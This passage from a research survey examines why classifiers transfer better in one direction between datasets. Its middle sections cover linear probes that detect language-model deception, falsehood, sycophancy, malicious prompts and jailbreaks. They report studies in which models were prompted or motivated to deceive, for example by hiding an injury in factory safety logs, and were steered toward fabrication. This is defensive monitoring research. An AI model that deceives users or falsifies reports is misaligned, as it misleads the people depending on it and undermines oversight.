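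Finally, the studies use different baselines. Hase and colleagues divide one gain by another, Kordi and colleagues subtract the score before training, and Pikus and colleagues report the gain on a whole test set. We can compare shortfalls only in Chen and colleagues' matrix, where the harder source does better, as we would expect if hard problems also teach the skills that easy ones need. This result resembles the hard-to-easy advantage that Gerace and colleagues traced to richer features.

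### Solving a hard problem and missing an easier one

A model can also solve a hard problem and fail on an easier version of it. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each hard question with an easier one that needs only some of the same steps or knowledge. In one pair, the easy question asks how many bedrooms are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard question adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows.

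Their consistency score is the probability of solving the easy question given that the model has solved the hard one:

consistency = sum of P(easy) × P(hard) / sum of P(hard)

where P is the model's success rate on each question and the sums run over all pairs. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average, 92.2% over mathematics, programming and following instructions. In mathematics it scored 96.8%, hardly more than its 96.2% accuracy on all the easy questions. Its success on a hard question was therefore almost no guide to whether it would solve the easy one. For the much weaker Llama 2 7B, the figures were 57.9% and 34.3%, so success on the hard question was more informative.

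GPT-4 misread some of the easy questions, made calculation errors, and in one case reached the right answer but then took an unnecessary step because the question contained irrelevant information. Overcomplication may be a more general cause of these mistakes. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports that shifting a model's activations towards those typical of easier problems shortened its answers and improved its accuracy.

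Leading models still miss easy questions, though less often. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks form 136 families of four similar questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But when they tried each question four times, they got all 16 answers in a family right for an average of only 85.8% of families.

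If 3% of answers were wrong at random, a model would get all 16 right in only 61% of families. The errors must therefore be concentrated in particular families. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception. People answered 90.8% of the families' original questions correctly, a lower rate than the best models achieved on single tries. Both rates depend on how the builders selected the questions. They kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had missed, and only families in which at least three of four people had solved the original question.

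This inconsistency differs from a directional gap between datasets because the same model answers both questions after the same training, which probably included easy and hard problems. The model's mistake on the easy question doesn't show that training on hard problems caused it, and the model may answer correctly on the next try.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the difficulty of training data affects consistency by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 2,500 GSM8K problems with different proportions of easy and hard ones. Consistency generally rose with the share of hard problems, but a mixture of 80% hard and 20% easy gave better results than hard problems alone.

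## Detectors of deception, falsehood and malicious prompts

Developers also train small classifiers to detect when a language model deceives a user, states something false or receives a malicious prompt. Natural cases are rare and hard to label, so researchers often stage them, for example by telling a model to lie. In use, the detector has to catch deception that nobody asked for, so transfer from staged to natural examples matters more in practice than transfer in the other direction. In one recent experiment, transfer from staged to natural examples was also worse.

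### How a probe works

As a language model reads or writes a text, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. To train a probe, a researcher records these lists for examples with known labels, at one layer and at chosen tokens, and fits a linear classifier:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are the activations, and the weights w and the constant b are learned in training. The probe flags any example that scores above zero. The weights define a direction in activation space, and b sets the threshold along it. A wrong direction or a wrong threshold can cause poor transfer, but only a wrong direction lowers AUC.

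The simplest choice of direction is the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested it on three models and three datasets of true and hallucinated statements. This single direction gave an average AUC of 0.834, compared with 0.952 for a probe that could weight all the activations freely. When they removed the direction from the activations, detection fell to chance. But the directions for different datasets were nearly at right angles, so a probe that is accurate on one dataset may be of little use on another.

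### Instructed and spontaneous deception

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 2024 Meta model. Every prompt gave the model a role and a fact, followed by a user's question about that fact. In the instructed dataset, the prompt also told the model to answer honestly, to fabricate or to omit the truth. In the spontaneous dataset, the prompt gave the model a motive to deceive but no instruction. In one example, the model compiles a factory's safety logs, and reporting an injury would bring a stop-work order and heavy fines.

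The instructed answers took their labels from the instruction. For the spontaneous ones, another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged whether each answer was deceptive.

| Source | Tested on instructed | Tested on spontaneous |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 1.000 | 0.893 |
| Spontaneous | 0.980 | 0.934 |

*Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive answers) at layer 35, averaged over three runs, from Luikham.*

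Spontaneous deception is the harder dataset by native score and the better source for transfer. The raw transfer scores in the two directions differ by 0.087, mostly because the native scores differ. The shortfall is 0.020 from spontaneous to instructed and 0.041 from instructed to spontaneous. The shortfall from instructed to spontaneous ranged from 0.026 to 0.056 over the three runs, so it was always the larger. The contrast is clearer in AUC, where the shortfalls are 0.001 and 0.063 respectively.

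The two probes also made different kinds of errors. The probe trained on spontaneous deception caught every instructed deception but raised false alarms on 4% of the honest answers. The probe trained on instructed deception missed 13% to 21% of the spontaneous deceptions, depending on the run.

Layer 35 is where transfer worked best. At the earlier layers the gap is much wider.

| Layer | Spontaneous to instructed | Instructed to spontaneous |
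|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.130 | 0.418 |
| 25 | 0.180 | 0.414 |
| 30 | 0.020 | 0.284 |
| 35 | 0.020 | 0.056 |
| 40 | 0.030 | 0.071 |

*Shortfall in balanced accuracy in one run, worked out from Luikham's scores.*

At layers 20 and 25, the probe trained on instructed deception scored 0.500 on spontaneous answers, no better than chance. A developer with only instructed examples would have had no warning of this, because the probe scored 1.000 on instructed deception at all five layers.

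The choice of token positions also favours the instructed source. Its score of 0.893 comes from a probe trained on the last token of the prompt and tested on the tokens of the answer, the combination that happened to transfer best. The other three scores in the first table come from probes trained and tested on the answer's tokens.

Transfer from instructed to spontaneous deception failed when all the probes used the answer's tokens and had to distinguish between fabrication, omission and honesty.

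| Source and target | Fabrication | Omission | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed to instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous to instructed | 1.000 | 0.920 | 0.940 |
| Spontaneous to spontaneous | 0.925 | 0.771 | 0.945 |
| Instructed to spontaneous | 0.164 | 0.393 | 0.995 |

*Share of each class that the probe identified correctly at layer 35, from Luikham.*

For fabrication, the shortfall is 0.761 when a probe is trained on instructed examples and tested on spontaneous ones, and zero in the other direction. A probe with a perfect score on instructed fabrications detected about one in six spontaneous ones.

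### Fainter traces or noisier labels

Luikham offers two possible explanations. The first is that spontaneous deception leaves fainter traces in the activations, so a probe that can detect those traces can also detect stronger ones. For example, suppose the same direction separates honest from deceptive answers in both datasets. Honest answers average 0 along this direction, spontaneous deceptions 3 and instructed deceptions 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. A probe trained on the spontaneous data would have its threshold at 1.5, halfway between the honest and deceptive averages, and a probe trained on the instructed data would have its threshold at 5.

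| Source | Tested on instructed | Tested on spontaneous |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 100 | 51 |
| Spontaneous | 97 | 93 |

*Balanced accuracy in per cent in the invented example.*

The probe trained on instructed deception misses 98% of the spontaneous deceptions but raises no false alarms. The other probe catches every instructed deception but raises a few false alarms. Luikham's probes made the same kinds of error, which supports this explanation.

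This explanation can't be complete, though. In the calculation, both probes rank the spontaneous answers in the same order, so their AUCs are equal, but the AUC of Luikham's instructed-trained probe was 0.063 lower than the other's. The probes' directions must therefore differ too. Luikham measured the cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. At layer 35 it was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception share a component, but each also contains something the other lacks.

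In the instructed dataset, that extra something may be the instruction. An order to deceive precedes every deceptive answer and no honest one, so it predicts the label perfectly, like a stronger version of the shortcut in the two-feature calculation. The spontaneous dataset has no such clue, and a probe trained on its prompts, before the answer begins, scored only 0.530. But the probe trained on the last token of the instructed prompts reached 0.893 on spontaneous answers, so it must have learned more than the wording of an order.

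Luikham's second explanation is that GPT-4.1 mini's labels contain more errors than labels taken from instructions, which may have kept the probe from relying on features peculiar to the spontaneous dataset. This is less convincing, because random errors don't change which feature the best classifier uses, and in the experiments with bird photographs they made networks rely more on the background. The judge's errors may also have been one-sided, since it sometimes counted an answer as an omission for leaving out a detail that the user didn't need. Such errors lower a probe's threshold, which would help it catch deception elsewhere, but they wouldn't improve its AUC.

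The instructed labels also may not have been cleaner. When the model was instructed to omit the truth, the judge rated its answers only about 80 out of 100 for omission on average, so some answers may not have followed the instruction.

The better source for detection was not always better for controlling the model. Luikham also steered the model by adding each direction to its activations while it wrote. On spontaneous prompts, the judge's average rating for fabrication rose from 6.2 to 84.8 with the instructed direction and to 45.9 with the spontaneous one. This fits the idea that instructed deception has the stronger trace, although the spontaneous direction had the larger effect on omission.

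All these results come from one model and from scenarios that GPT-5 mini wrote. The direction of the gap is consistent across runs and layers, but its size could be quite different in another model.

### Kinds of falsehood

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to detect several kinds of falsehood. Five datasets cover definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In a sixth, the model lies sycophantically by abandoning its earlier answer to a science question because a user with impressive credentials prefers another. In a seventh, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues label true statements in this dataset as lies because they violate the user's expectation.

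Every probe had an AUC above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes trained on any one of the five ordinary kinds of lies also worked well on the other four, but their AUC was only about 0.55 on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds.

An AUC of 0.28 shows that the probe had learned a good deal about truth, but under a label convention that called true statements lies. Inverting its answers would raise the AUC to 0.72. Inverted labels alone should have pushed the AUC below 0.5 in both directions, but ordinary probes scored slightly above 0.5. The gap of roughly 0.27 in raw AUC therefore depends on the direction of transfer, and its cause is unclear. Perhaps the model represents statements differently when it is pretending.

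Transfer between sycophantic lying and other kinds of falsehood, by contrast, is weak in both directions. Probes trained on the four kinds of truth other than ethics scored 0.62 on sycophancy, and a probe trained on sycophancy scored 0.60 on definitions. In the version of the model before post-training, the stage that turns it into a chat assistant, the score on sycophancy was 0.74. How well a probe transfers can thus depend on the model's training.

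A similarity measure from the same study shows how the geometry of probes can be directional. The ordinary cosine between two probes is the same whichever is the source, and it accounted for 56% of the variance in transfer AUC. Ying and colleagues got 98% with a version that takes account of how much the activations vary in the target:

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A) × (w_B · Σw_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the source and target probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Swapping source and target changes Σ, so the similarity can change too.

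Suppose there are only two activations. The probe for dataset A adds them together, and the probe for dataset B uses only the first. In B, the first activation has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.01, so the similarity from A to B is 0.995. In A, the variances are 1 and 9, so the similarity from B to A is 0.32. A is the better source because the second activation varies widely in its examples but hardly at all in B's, which is the coverage argument in geometric form.

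Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, tested whether a probe can detect if a model's own answer to a question is correct. They trained probes on seven question-answering datasets, using a method that sets most weights to zero. Most pairs of probes shared fewer than 15% of their activations. The probes for two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, shared more than 30% and transferred well to each other. The mathematics and biology probes had little in common with the others. These results show that transfer is weak, but they can't show whether it is worse in one direction, because overlap and cosine similarity are symmetric measures.

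Both studies imply that one probe can detect many kinds of falsehood if its training data includes them, but may miss a new kind, even though they seem to disagree about whether a general truth direction exists. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their datasets at once did well on each of them. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on six datasets did much worse on a seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. When they added the seventh to the training data, the probe nearly matched that score.

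Making a probe more cautious on new data can also make it miss more correct answers. Azizian and colleagues tried to keep the share of wrong answers that a probe accepts below 30% on an unseen task. The strictest method lowered that share to 9% on average, but it also lowered the share of correct answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

Another approach is to limit what a probe can learn. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions in the roles of deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. They found the three main directions in which the average activations for these roles differed, and trained probes only on the activations' projections onto those directions. They did the same with sycophantic and blunt characters. Across five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets,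 most transfers between datasets improved, especially those that had been poor, but some probes did worse on the dataset they were trained on. The sycophancy test sets contain only 22 to 40 examples each, so individual scores on them are imprecise.

### Labels that depend on missing evidence

In one fact-checking study, the hardest dataset was the worst source for transfer. In *Latent Fact-Checking*, Barcelos, Parraga and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction of falsehood in eleven models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. They followed each claim with the answer "true" or "false", averaged the difference in activations, and classified new claims by their position along the resulting direction.

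The three datasets contain claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed. AVeriTeC's labels depend on web evidence that the models never saw. Averaged over the eleven models, native accuracy was 62% on AVeriTeC, 67% on LIAR and 72% on FACTors. Directions from AVeriTeC lost up to 20% of the in-domain accuracy when applied to FACTors and gave inconsistent results on LIAR. Between FACTors and LIAR, the loss was 5% to 10% both ways.

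The results differ clearly by training dataset, but transfer between LIAR and FACTors is nearly symmetric. Each test set had only 100 claims, which gives a standard error of almost 5 points for any one model. The contrast probably arises because AVeriTeC's inputs lack the information that determines the label, which makes the dataset hard and gives a probe little to learn that it could use on other datasets.

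### Malicious prompts with a whole dataset held out

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared two ways of testing probes that detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. Ordinary cross-validation pools the datasets, splits the pool at random into five parts, and tests a probe on each part after training it on the other four, so every dataset appears in both the training and test data. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the probe is trained on all the datasets but one and tested on the one left out.

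| Model | Cross-validation | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

*AUC over all test prompts, from Fomin.*

The second column may slightly exaggerate the problem because it pools the scores of a different probe for each held-out dataset, and those scores may not be on the same scale. Measuring accuracy on each dataset separately avoids this. For six datasets with official test sets, Fomin compared a probe that had trained on the dataset's other examples with one that had not. The difference in accuracy, which is close to a shortfall, ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points. For a collection of ordinary emails, accuracy was 99.2% with that training and 82.6% without it.

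Part of the reason is that six of the datasets in the pool contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a probe can get their labels right by identifying the dataset. A linear classifier identified the dataset from Llama's activations 89.1% of the time. But single-class datasets don't explain the whole drop, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on average among five datasets that contain both classes.

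To see which features the probes relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. For each feature, he calculated

retention = smallest value of (weight without a dataset / weight with all datasets)

over all the datasets left out in turn. A feature with a retention below 0.5 loses at least half its weight, or changes sign, when one particular dataset is missing. This was true of 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama and 44% for Gemma. The cut-off is arbitrary, and moving it to 0.3 or 0.7 changes the share to between 14% and 56%.

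These features look like shortcuts, but Fomin does not claim they cause the gap. Removing all 14 from the Llama probe changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information.

Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the datasets and penalising features that reveal the dataset, changed performance on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from deleting the 16 directions that best identify the dataset. This raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one held-out dataset and lowered it by 34.4 on another, whereas deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset evidently overlap with those that identify a malicious prompt, so deleting the first set also damages the second.

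Leaving out one dataset can also be too easy a test when the training data still include a similar one. Two of Fomin's datasets consist of direct harmful requests. The probe detected 71.1% of these requests when it could train on the other dataset, and 44.6% when he held out both.

These results show that transfer to a new dataset is weak and hard to predict. On one dataset, detection ranged from 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B to zero with the smallest Qwen model. The results don't measure whether transfer works better in one direction than the other, because the probe always trains on many datasets and is tested on a single new one.

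### Jailbreak detectors in both directions

In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules) on every ordered pair of four datasets. They fine-tuned a separate text encoder on each source dataset to move harmful and benign texts apart, then trained a linear classifier on the encoder's output. They did not use the activations of the model under attack.

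| Source | WildGuardMix | WildJailbreak | BeaverTailsQA | TomGibbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 94.4 | 92.5 | 68.3 | 77.6 |
| WildJailbreak | 90.6 | 95.5 | 58.3 | 72.9 |
| BeaverTailsQA | 74.3 | 68.4 | 82.2 | 66.6 |
| TomGibbs | 57.3 | 59.7 | 57.8 | 95.3 |

*Accuracy of the linear classifier in per cent, from Qiu and Li.*

BeaverTailsQA is the hardest dataset by native score. In all three of its pairs, it is the better source by raw accuracy but the worse one by shortfall. From BeaverTailsQA to WildJailbreak, for example, the raw score is 68.4 and the shortfall is 27.2 points, compared with 58.3 and 23.9 points in the other direction. The same reversals appear with Qiu and Li's own detector, which replaces the linear classifier with distances to typical harmful and benign examples.

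Transfer is poor in both directions in these pairs, probably because the labels describe different things. The labels in the other datasets describe what the user wrote, but BeaverTailsQA's annotators judged a question together with its answer, so the same question can be labeled harmful with one answer and benign with another.

WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak transfer well to each other, with shortfalls of 3.1 and 3.9 points. Some prompts appear in the training data of one and the test data of the other, which inflates both scores.

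The largest directional gap is between WildGuardMix and TomGibbs, with a shortfall of 17.7 points when transferring from WildGuardMix to TomGibbs and 37.2 points in the other direction. Classifiers trained on TomGibbs flagged 72% to 91% of the benign texts in the other datasets. A badly placed threshold explains some of this. On BeaverTailsQA, the TomGibbs classifier had a higher AUC than the WildJailbreak one (0.660 against 0.595) but slightly lower accuracy. The small amount of training data may be another reason, since TomGibbs supplied only 2,880 examples, compared with 36,000 from each of the other datasets.

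## How to tell the causes apart

Some explanations for a directional gap are trivial. One dataset may be larger or have a more lopsided mix of labels, or one training run may have been lucky. It saves work to rule these out first, then find out whether the gap comes from the source or the target, and only then test particular causes.

### Filling the matrix

The first step is to train the same kind of model on each dataset and test each model on all of the datasets, including its own. The datasets should have the same number of training examples and the same share of each label, both in training and in testing. Each run should be repeated with several random seeds, and any example that appears in more than one dataset should be removed. If the gap disappears under these controls, none of the six causes is needed to explain it.

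Matching the sizes of the training sets helps researchers find the cause of the asymmetry, but a developer choosing between two sources may reasonably prefer the larger one because it is larger.

### Source effects and target effects

The next step is to split each score into four parts:

score from A to B = overall mean + source effect of A + target effect of B + remainder

The source effect measures how far above or below average models score after training on a given dataset, across all test sets. The target effect measures how much easier or harder a dataset is than average, across all training sets. The remainder is specific to the pair of training and test sets. It is positive when models score higher than the two effects predict, perhaps because the datasets share a shortcut, and negative when they score lower.

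The directional gap in raw score is then

S(A, B) − S(B, A) = (source A − source B) + (target B − target A) + difference in remainders

A target effect alone can produce a large gap between the two transfer directions. Suppose the overall mean score is 75, all datasets are equally good to train on, and the target effects are +10 for A and −10 for B. A model trained on A then scores 65 on B, while a model trained on B scores 85 on A.

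Target effects cancel in the shortfall because it compares two models on the same target, and source effects cancel in the drop because it compares one model on two targets. With only two datasets, half the gap in shortfall between the two transfer directions is the difference between the datasets' source effects, and half the gap in drop is the difference between their target effects.

The causes affect different parts of this split. Errors in a test set lower the target effect. Narrow coverage, a shortcut in the training data and one-sided labelling errors all lower the source effect. When two datasets have conflicting label conventions, the remainder for that pair is negative.

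### An easy target in the EEG data

In *Robust and Clinically Reliable EEG Biomarkers*, Rasmussen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect Parkinson's disease from electroencephalograms (EEG), which record the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes. Their 285 participants came from five American sites.

| Source | New Mexico | Iowa | San Diego | Oregon | South Dakota |
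|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | – | 72.7 | 63.2 | 70.9 | 87.7 |
| Iowa | 65.8 | – | 65.6 | 69.4 | 88.2 |
| San Diego | 60.6 | 72.9 | – | 67.5 | 83.8 |
| Oregon | 63.7 | 72.7 | 59.9 | – | 84.8 |
| South Dakota | 60.6 | 73.5 | 63.7 | 68.2 | – |

*Accuracy in per cent with all electrodes, from Rasmussen and colleagues.*

Fitting the two kinds of effect to the 20 cells by least squares leads to a different conclusion from that of Rasmussen and colleagues. They conclude that South Dakota is an easy target and a less reliable source, and that San Diego is the opposite. The raw scores seem to support this. The largest gap is between New Mexico and South Dakota, at 87.7 in one direction and 60.6 in the other.

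| Site | Source effect | Target effect | Score of the constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | +0.9 | −7.9 | 51.8 |
| Iowa | +2.2 | +2.7 | 66.4 |
| San Diego | −1.6 | −8.1 | 51.6 |
| Oregon | −1.0 | −2.0 | 64.4 |
| South Dakota | −0.5 | +15.2 | 76.5 |

*Effects in percentage points and accuracy in per cent, worked out from the figures in Rasmussen and colleagues.*

South Dakota is an average source. Its row has the lowest mean only because it is the one row without a score on South Dakota, the easiest target. On the three targets they share, models trained on South Dakota average 68.5% and models trained on New Mexico average 68.9%. San Diego looks like a good source because its row leaves out San Diego, a difficult target. Of the 27.1 points between New Mexico and South Dakota, target effects account for 23.1 and source effects for 1.3. Over the whole matrix, the choice of target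 alone explains 96% of the variance.

Most of South Dakota's target effect comes from its mix of participants. Thirteen of its 17 participants have Parkinson's disease, so a model that always gives that diagnosis scores 76.5%. The average transferred model beats the constant answer by 9.7 points in South Dakota and by 10.9 in New Mexico, so by this standard South Dakota isn't unusually easy. The study's best result on an unseen site, 94.1%, is for South Dakota, where one participant changes the accuracy by 5.9 points.

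The true source effects may be larger than these. The column averages match the averages over mixtures of one to four sites, so each cell seems to average over all the training mixtures that include the row's site, which blurs the differences between sources. When the networks trained on one site at a time, accuracy on a given target varied between sources with a standard deviation of 1.9 to 9.3 points. The sites also differ in size, from 17 to 122 participants, and the matrix has no native scores, so shortfalls can't be calculated from it.

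### A poor source in the infant-cry data

The split leads to the opposite conclusion for recordings of crying babies. In *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?*, Wu (2026) trained linear probes to separate cries of pain or discomfort from other sounds, using features from four pretrained audio models and one set of handcrafted features. The largest gap, 0.196, was for the speech model wav2vec2 on CryClass and the crowdsourced donateacry.

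| Source | Tested on CryClass | Tested on donateacry |
|---|---|---|
| CryClass | 0.736 | 0.786 |
| donateacry | 0.590 | 0.571 |

*Macro-F1 (F1 averaged equally over the classes), from Wu.*

Donateacry is the harder dataset by native score, but it is a poor source even for itself, since the probe trained on CryClass does better on it than its own probe. The shortfall is −0.215 from CryClass to donateacry and 0.146 in the other direction, so the gap in shortfall is 0.361, larger than the raw gap. Half of that, about 0.18, is the difference in source effects, so target effects account for less than 0.02 of the raw gap.

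The raw gap reverses for the handcrafted features, which score 0.455 from CryClass to donateacry and 0.555 from donateacry to CryClass. When the gap is measured in shortfall instead, CryClass is the better source for all five feature sets.

CryClass also had more training clips than donateacry, 541 against 315. When Wu cut CryClass to 315 clips, the wav2vec2 score on donateacry fell from 0.786 to 0.670, which reduced the raw gap to 0.080. More than half of the original gap therefore came from the extra clips. Training on the smaller CryClass set still gave a higher score than training on donateacry's own data, but the confidence interval for the difference, based on three random subsets, includes zero.

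Two other checks ruled out simpler explanations. The "other sounds" differ between the collections, so Wu repeated the test with only hunger and pain, which both collections contain, and the gap hardly changed (0.193). The audit also found 157 pairs of near-identical clips across the two collections. When these were removed, the CryClass probe's advantage on donateacry grew.

### Guessing the dataset

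A classifier that predicts which dataset an example comes from takes little compute to train, and researchers have used such classifiers on more than photographs. In the EEG study, the classifier was right more than 90% of the time in most tests. Saleknia and Sabokrou cite a similar study of brain scans, in which the classifier was 71.5% accurate. These results show that a model could learn to recognize the site instead of the disease, but they don't establish that a particular model did so.

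The test needs a control, such as the one Liu and He ran. They drew three random samples from one collection of photographs and trained a network to tell them apart. The network could memorise small samples completely, but it did no better than chance on new images.

Finding out which feature the classifier uses is harder. Liu and He degraded their images to remove technical traces, and accuracy fell from 84.7% to 75.1% with strong noise and 78.1% with strong blur. They concluded that such traces weren't the main factor. Saleknia and Sabokrou then trained networks only on the difference between each image and a copy that had been shrunk and enlarged again. Those networks reached 88% to 89% accuracy, so a feature can survive several kinds of damage and still be unrelated to content.

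A dataset classifier can also provide the density ratio from the coverage argument. If it trains on equal numbers of examples from each dataset and its probabilities are accurate, then

q/p = P(target | input) / P(source | input)

If a classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart gives an input a 98% probability of coming from the target, inputs like it are 49 times as common there as in the source. If thin coverage is the cause, a transferred model's errors should be concentrated on inputs with high ratios. A difference in label conventions also produces errors on inputs that are equally common in both datasets. Shortcuts are harder to separate from coverage this way, because cases that contradict a shortcut are rare in the source too. The classifier must ignore technical traces such as image size, which would otherwise dominate the ratio.

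A single accuracy figure for both directions can't explain why transfer is better in one of them. Liu and He also trained networks without labels on each of six collections and measured their loss on all six (lower is better). When tested on the collection they were trained on, networks have almost the same loss for YFCC, which consists of photographs from Flickr, and DataComp, a broad sample of web images (1.761 and 1.772). But training on YFCC and testing on DataComp gives a loss of 2.668, while the reverse gives 2.216. Averaged over all six collections, the loss differs by 0.27 between the two as training sets and by only 0.03 between them as test sets, so most of the gap comes from the training set. Coverage is a plausible cause, because people who browsed the collections noticed many logos, advertisements and product pictures in DataComp, but mostly people and scenery in YFCC.

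The classifier's accuracy does give some indication of the size of the loss. DataComp and LAION come from the same web crawl, and on each dataset, networks trained on the other did nearly as well as networks trained on that dataset itself. Dataset classifiers scored 62.8% to 72.1% on the four three-dataset combinations that included both, compared with 82.8% to 92.7% on the other sixteen.

### Testing for single causes

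Researchers can look for annotation artefacts by training a partial-input model, such as a hypothesis-only one, and testing it on every dataset. If it beats the constant answer on both source and target, the two datasets share a clue. If it does so only on the source, the clue is useless or misleading on the target, and the model's AUC on the target can show which. A model that sees the whole input may still ignore the clue.

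To check whether label conventions or label noise are the cause, people can relabel the same random sample of the target twice, once by the source's rule and once by the target's own. They shouldn't see the old labels or the model's answers. Mixing in some examples from the source shows whether they have learned its rule, which may never have been written down.

Suppose a transferred model scores 57% on a sample of 400 test examples. If relabeling the sample by the source dataset's rule raises the score to 85%, the difference in labeling conventions explains 28 points. If correcting the labels by the target dataset's own rule raises both this score and the native model's score, the test set contained errors. If neither change to the labels raises the score, the model is wrong by both rules, and the likely causes are poor coverage in the training data or a shortcut the model learned. With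 400 examples, each score has a standard error of up to 2.5 points.

Sometimes this test can be done without extra work because two datasets already contain the same example with different labels. Wu found 349 groups of identical recordings with conflicting labels among the original crying collections. In 292 of them, one label was "hungry" and another was not. But some of these conflicts may come from people copying and renaming files rather than listening again.

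Researchers can test for a shortcut by retraining the model on data in which the suspected feature no longer predicts the label, but they must first identify the feature. *ConceptScope* (2025) describes a way to do this for photographs by sorting visual concepts into three groups. Target concepts are those whose absence makes an image hard to classify. Context concepts accompany a class without being necessary. Bias concepts are context concepts that appear with the class unusually often, such as sand in pictures of sea turtles.

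Balancing usually means discarding examples, so a model trained on the balanced set should be compared with one trained on a random subset of the same size. If the model relies on a shortcut, balancing should raise its score mainly on cases that contradict the feature. If the score doesn't improve, the feature could still be the cause, because balancing was the worst choice for some of Chou and Hoang's networks, and the added HANS examples replaced the old shortcut with a new one.

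When a dataset's builders made it hard by testing examples against a model, researchers can repeat the measurement with an unrelated model. If the shortfall shrinks, part of the difficulty was specific to the model the builders used.

| Cause | Trace in the transfer matrix | Test | Result that supports the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Low source effect for the narrower dataset | Add the missing cases, labelled by the source's rule | Errors on those cases disappear |
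| Shortcut feature | Low source effect, sometimes with scores below chance | Retrain with the feature balanced | Contrary cases improve more than with a random subset |
| Annotation artefact | High native score on the dataset that contains it | Train on partial input | The model beats the constant answer |
| Label convention | Negative remainder for the pair | Relabel the target by the source's rule | The transfer score rises |
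| Label noise in the test set | Low target effect | Relabel the target by its own rule | Native and transfer scores both rise |
| Label noise in the training set | Low source effect | Retrain on corrected labels | Transfer scores rise |
| Manufactured difficulty | Low target effect, lowest for models like the one used for selection | Test an unrelated model | The shortfall shrinks |

These traces can overlap. For example, a shortcut that two datasets share raises the remainder for that pair and lowers the source effect elsewhere.

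### What a successful remedy proves

If a remedy works, whatever it added was enough to repair the model, but the model may not have failed for lack of it. Adding target examples to the training set brings in the missing cases, the target's label convention and its artefacts together. The Japanese experiment therefore couldn't identify the cause, even though adding 4,500 SICK pairs removed nearly all of the shortfall.

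A remedy that fails can be more informative than one that works. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also trained their six models on SNLI and MultiNLI together. BERT's accuracy on SICK was 55.0% with MultiNLI alone, 56.9% with SNLI alone and 59.1% with both. The combined score is still 27.6 points below that of BERT trained on SICK, and less than three points above the score from always giving the most common label. For the other five models, training on both changed accuracy by −1.2 to +0.9 points compared with the better single source.

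The mixture of SNLI and MultiNLI had 942,854 pairs, six kinds of text including captions, and the vocabulary of both datasets, so a lack of data or genre variety can't be the main reason for the failure on SICK. The remaining possible causes are properties that the two datasets share, including the procedure used to write them, how the workers understood "contradiction", and any construction that both groups of workers rarely used.

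In Liu and He's experiment, with the total number of training images held constant, a network trained on a mixture of all six image collections had the lowest average loss. But a sixth of the mixture came from the same collection as each test set. Even though the mixture included DataComp images, a network trained only on LAION had a lower loss on DataComp (1.787 against 1.822), so a close match can help more than variety.

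The infant-cry study shows that a remedy can raise a score without showing what caused the failure. Wu compared two ways of merging CryClass and donateacry. One kept each collection's labels as separate classes, so "hungry" in one and "Hungry" in the other counted as different answers. The other mapped them to common classes. With features from the audio model CLAP, mapping raised the score on donateacry from 0.435 to 0.806. Conflicting labeling conventions may not explain this gain, because the unmapped version also had to identify which collection each clip came from. Matching the label names might have helped as much, but Wu did not test that. Mapped training was also not always best, since wav2vec2 scored 0.706 on donateacry with it and 0.786 after training on CryClass alone.

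### Whether one target predicts another

A diagnosis or remedy that works for one target dataset may not work for another. In December 2025, Boglioni and colleagues examined this by fine-tuning OPT and OLMo2 models on SNLI or MultiNLI. They measured accuracy on the source dataset and seven other NLI test sets at many points during training.

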